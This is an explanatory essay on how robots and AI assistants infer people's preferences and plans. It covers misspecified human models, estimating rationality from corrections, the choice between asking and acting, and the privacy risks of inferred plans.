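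A misinterpreted correction can also lead to more corrections. In Bobu and colleagues' study, a robot that misinterpreted a push changed something that had been right, and the participant had to push again to restore it. That second push is evidence of the robot's mistake, but a robot that hasn't detected the mistake will treat the push as evidence of a new preference.

An assistant could give more weight to what users do unprompted, such as opening a slide file themselves, but it would learn more slowly because it would also discount many sincere responses. Fisac and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that people do not react to the drone. That assumption may be reasonable for a small drone in a large room, but not for an assistant whose purpose is to influence what the user does next.

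### Which mistaken assumptions are harmless?

No model of a person is exact, so it matters which errors still allow a learner to infer the right preferences. Skalse and Abate's 2023 paper examines this for a learner with unlimited data. If the learned reward function only has to lead to the same best behaviour as the true one, the Boltzmann model tolerates a wide range of errors. It works for anyone who takes the best action more often than any other and takes every action at least occasionally. For example, someone who picks the best of three drafts 50% of the time and the worst 45% of the time does not fit the Boltzmann formula, but the learner will still identify the best draft. A model that assumes people always choose perfectly tolerates no errors.

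A stricter test is whether the learned reward function ranks every policy correctly, from best to worst. The only error the Boltzmann model can contain and still pass this test is a wrong value of β. A learner that sets β at twice its true value will infer differences between options that are half as large as they should be, but in the right order. This result assumes unlimited observations, so that careless choices average out. The earlier finding that overestimating β is particularly harmful applies when there are only a few observations, because the learner then gives each careless choice too much weight.

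None of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong account of what actions do. The 2023 analysis could not distinguish small errors in the reward from large ones, so *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures their size. Its scale runs from 0, where two reward functions rank all policies identically, to 1, where they rank them in opposite orders, and almost all pairs are about 0.5 apart. The paper proves that if the discount factor is even slightly wrong, the distance between the learned and true reward functions is not guaranteed to be below 0.5. In the worst case, the learned reward function is therefore no closer to the true one than a random guess.

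For example, suppose the person choosing between sending the report and making slides has a discount factor of 0.90, but the observer assumes 0.88. The observer correctly infers from how consistently the person makes slides that the slides and talk are together worth 9, compared with 8 for sending the report. It then looks for rewards that add up to 9 when discounted at 0.88.

| Reward function | Making slides | Giving the talk | Total at 0.88 | Total at 0.90 |
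|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0 | 10 | 8.8 | 9.0 |
| Inferred, moderate | 0 | 10.23 | 9.0 | 9.2 |
| Inferred, extreme | 97 | −100 | 9.0 | 7.0 |

Both inferred reward functions fit the person's behaviour perfectly. But an assistant that adopts the extreme one and plans with the person's real discount factor will send the report, because 7 is less than 8. An observer that had used a discount factor of 0.90 from the start could not have made this mistake, because every reward function that fitted the behaviour would have added up to 9 at that rate.

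The extreme reward function describes someone who loves making slides and dreads giving talks. The decision in this example reverses only if the talk is worth less than −50. If the observer had assumed 0.899, the threshold would be −1,000. The theorem covers arbitrarily small errors because it allows such rewards, and a prior that made them improbable would remove most of the danger here. Skalse and Abate agree that ruling out some reward functions might avoid the problem, but warn against ruling out the true one.

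Errors about the world cause a similar problem. On a slippery floor, a person who steps right might move straight right, up and right, or down and right with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 for each of these moves. Another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1 per step, so they lead to the same behaviour. On a dry floor, where every step goes straight, the first reward function favours walking right and the second favours avoiding it. An observer who doesn't know that the floor was slippery can't be sure of recovering the right one. A user's hidden plan can mislead an assistant in the same way, because it changes what the user expects each action to lead to.

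These are worst cases, so they don't show how often a small error does great harm. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, also find that small biases chosen by an adversary can produce arbitrarily large errors. But they prove that, under certain assumptions, the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model of the person, and they support this with simulated and human data. Skalse and Abate object that the proof requires a single reward function to fit the data best, which is rarely true, and that many of the paper's results rely on a technical condition that may not hold in practice. They also criticise its measure of error, because two reward functions can be very close by that measure and still rank policies in opposite orders. Improving a model of people is still worthwhile, but a developer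 can't assume that the inferred preferences are nearly correct just because the model is.

### Is a wrong plan worse than no plan?

An assistant that ignores plans makes the error in the bottom left cell of the first table, where someone making slides appears to like long text. An assistant that infers the wrong plan can make the error in the top right cell. If both errors are equally bad, inferring plans helps only if it is wrong less often than ignoring them. Suppose 20% of the users who pick the long draft are making slides. Ignoring plans is then wrong for those users, so an assistant that commits to one guess has to be right more than 80% of the time to do better.

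A wrong guess about a person's plan may do more harm than a wrong guess about a single preference. Wrongly believing that someone likes long text affects only the length of what the assistant writes, while wrongly believing that they are preparing a talk may lead it to shorten the text, create a slide file and look for a projector. The assistant uses a plan to predict what the person wants in many situations, so a correct plan is very useful, but a confident mistake affects just as many situations. The assistant can also interpret contrary feedback as consistent with the wrong plan. If the user replaces the bullet points with full sentences, for example, it may conclude that they are writing speaker's notes.

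*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) compares two ways for a robot to interpret a person's behaviour and provides some evidence that the simpler one is safer. The literal reading assumes that the person is just doing the task. The pedagogic reading assumes that the person is also choosing actions to teach the robot, so what they leave out is informative too. For example, if a user corrects one paragraph, a pedagogic reading might take this as approval of the others, when the user may have run out of time. Milli and Dragan prove that the literal reading is more robust when the robot might be wrong about whether the person is teaching it, and their experiments with human data support this.

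But simple assumptions about people can also be badly wrong. *Human irrationality* (2021) tested a robot that applies the Boltzmann model to simulated people with other biases. In one grid world, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because they can't see the one further away. The robot infers that the far reward can't be much better. Using the wrong model harmed the robot's inferences far more than the biases themselves did. Some biases made people's preferences easier to infer when the robot knew about them.

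The results are compatible, because a more detailed assumption makes each action more informative but causes larger errors when it is false. An assistant has good reason to model a plan when it has specific evidence, such as a slide file the user opened. If its only evidence is a choice that several plans would explain equally well, it does better to average over those plans.

### Learning less from what doesn't fit

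An assistant that considers several possible plans is less likely to settle on the wrong one too soon. MindZero's helper, for example, saved a simulated person much less time when it could consider only one goal. But considering several plans takes more computation, since each needs its own predictions, and sometimes delays help, since the assistant may wait for evidence it turns out not to need. It also offers no protection if every plan the assistant considers is wrong.

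For that, Bobu and colleagues gave their robot a way to notice that a correction made no sense. The robot measures how much a push changed something it knows about, such as the cup's height, and calculates the lightest push that would have had the same effect. It then estimates

$$\hat{\beta} = \frac{k}{2\left(\lVert u \rVert^2 - \lVert u^* \rVert^2\right)}$$

where u is the person's push, u\* is the lightest equivalent push and k is the number of dimensions in which the person can push. With k = 7 and a push whose squared strength is 10, the estimate is 3.5 if the lightest equivalent has a squared strength of 9, and 0.44 if it has a squared strength of 2. A low value suggests that the person was pushing for some other reason. The robot converts the estimate into a probability that the correction concerned something it measures, and learns less when this probability is low.

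Twelve people tested the method by correcting a robot arm as it carried a cup. When they corrected something the robot did not measure, it ended up behaving significantly closer to what they wanted than a robot that learned fully from every push. When they corrected something it did measure, the two methods did not differ significantly. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the method. This is good evidence that the method prevents harm, although the study was small and ten of the participants had technical backgrounds. But the method doesn't identify what the person wanted, and participants did not rate it significantly better at doing the task their way.

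*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) applies the idea to complete demonstrations. The robot estimates the reward and β together. When someone imperfectly guided its arm towards a goal it could represent, the robot identified the goal with slightly less confidence. When a simulated demonstration kept the cup away from a person's body, which the robot could not represent, the robot spread its probability almost evenly over all the goals and the lowest values of β. The calculation was too slow for live corrections, so those needed an approximation.

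Fisac and colleagues' drone updates β at every moment and treats it as a measure of confidence in its own model. Suppose, to simplify, that a person can step forward or sideways, and that stepping forward is worth 1 more than stepping sideways if the drone is right about the person's goal. The probability of a sideways step is about 0.00005 at β = 10 and 0.49 at β = 0.05. If these two values of β start out equally probable, a single sideways step raises the probability that β is 0.05 to more than 99.9%. The drone then predicts that the person could go almost anywhere, and keeps its distance.

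In the simulations with the coffee spill, this drone almost always stayed at a safe distance and reached its destination sooner than drones with fixed high or low confidence. When people headed for a goal missing from its model, it came about as close to them as the other drones did but arrived several seconds sooner. When its model was right, it did no worse than the others. These results concern collisions, not preferences, and the recorded walkers could not respond to the drone. Every method also faces a trade-off, because a robot that allows for every possible movement may find no safe path.

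In preference learning, an assistant may likewise ignore feedback it should have used. A low β can mean that the person's plan is missing from the list, or that the person is clumsy, tired or new to the task. An assistant that discounts all feedback with a low β would learn least from the people who find it hardest to express what they want.

### Asking, and showing the plan

An assistant can avoid acting on a wrong guess by asking first. The question is worthwhile if

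$$P(\text{plan is wrong}) \times \text{cost of the mistake} > \text{cost of asking}$$

After the user copied bullet points into a slide file, there was a 13% chance that they were not making slides. If a wrong guess would take the user two minutes to fix, the expected loss is about 16 seconds, so a question that takes 20 seconds is not worth asking. If the assistant is about to send the slides to a client and a mistake would take two hours to repair, the expected loss is more than 15 minutes, and the assistant should ask.

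The rule fails when the assistant is confident but wrong. If it puts the probability of error at 0.1%, the expected loss from the two-hour mistake is about 7 seconds, and it will send the slides without asking. For steps that are hard or impossible to undo, developers could require the assistant to ask for confirmation however sure it is. Users would then have to confirm many correct actions, and might start to approve them without reading.

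Answers can also mislead, since people sometimes answer wrongly and language models may invent extra goals after reading the answers. An assistant should treat an answer as strong evidence that later behaviour can still outweigh.

Alternatively, the assistant can show the user the plan it has inferred, for example in a line above the draft that reads "Preparing slides for Thursday's talk". The user can then correct a wrong plan before it affects anything else, and can supply one that was not on the assistant's list. From the correction, the assistant also learns which earlier choices to reinterpret, which it would not learn from an edit to the draft. Checking the plan takes some attention, though, and users who are busy or have no firm plan may accept whatever sounds plausible. Silence is therefore weak evidence that the plan is right, and an assistant that treats it as confirmation will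 again be counting its own guess as evidence. The case for showing plans rests mostly on reasoning like this, and a useful test would be to show people wrong plans on purpose and count how many they correct.

### What the records reveal

Plans are easiest to see in long records of one person, so an assistant benefits from access to several programs, including the user's calendar. But an assistant that can read the calendar to find a talk can also see medical appointments and job interviews. Its records will also include information about colleagues and relatives who never agreed to take part.

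Inferred plans can be more sensitive than the records they are inferred from. Someone who updates their CV, looks up their notice period and compares rents in another city may not have told anyone that they are thinking of leaving. An assistant that infers this has created information that an employer, a court or a thief might want. If the inference is wrong, the person may be held responsible for a plan they never had.

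Developers could keep only the conclusion, such as an 87% probability of slides, and delete the actions behind it. This reduces what a leak would expose but makes errors harder to repair. If the assistant later discovers that the user was still learning the program, or never saw one of the options, it needs the original actions to correct what it learned. Running a small model on the user's device would keep the records away from the company, though not from other people who use the device. Asking is often more private, because "Is this for slides?" gets the assistant the one fact it needs without a month of observation.
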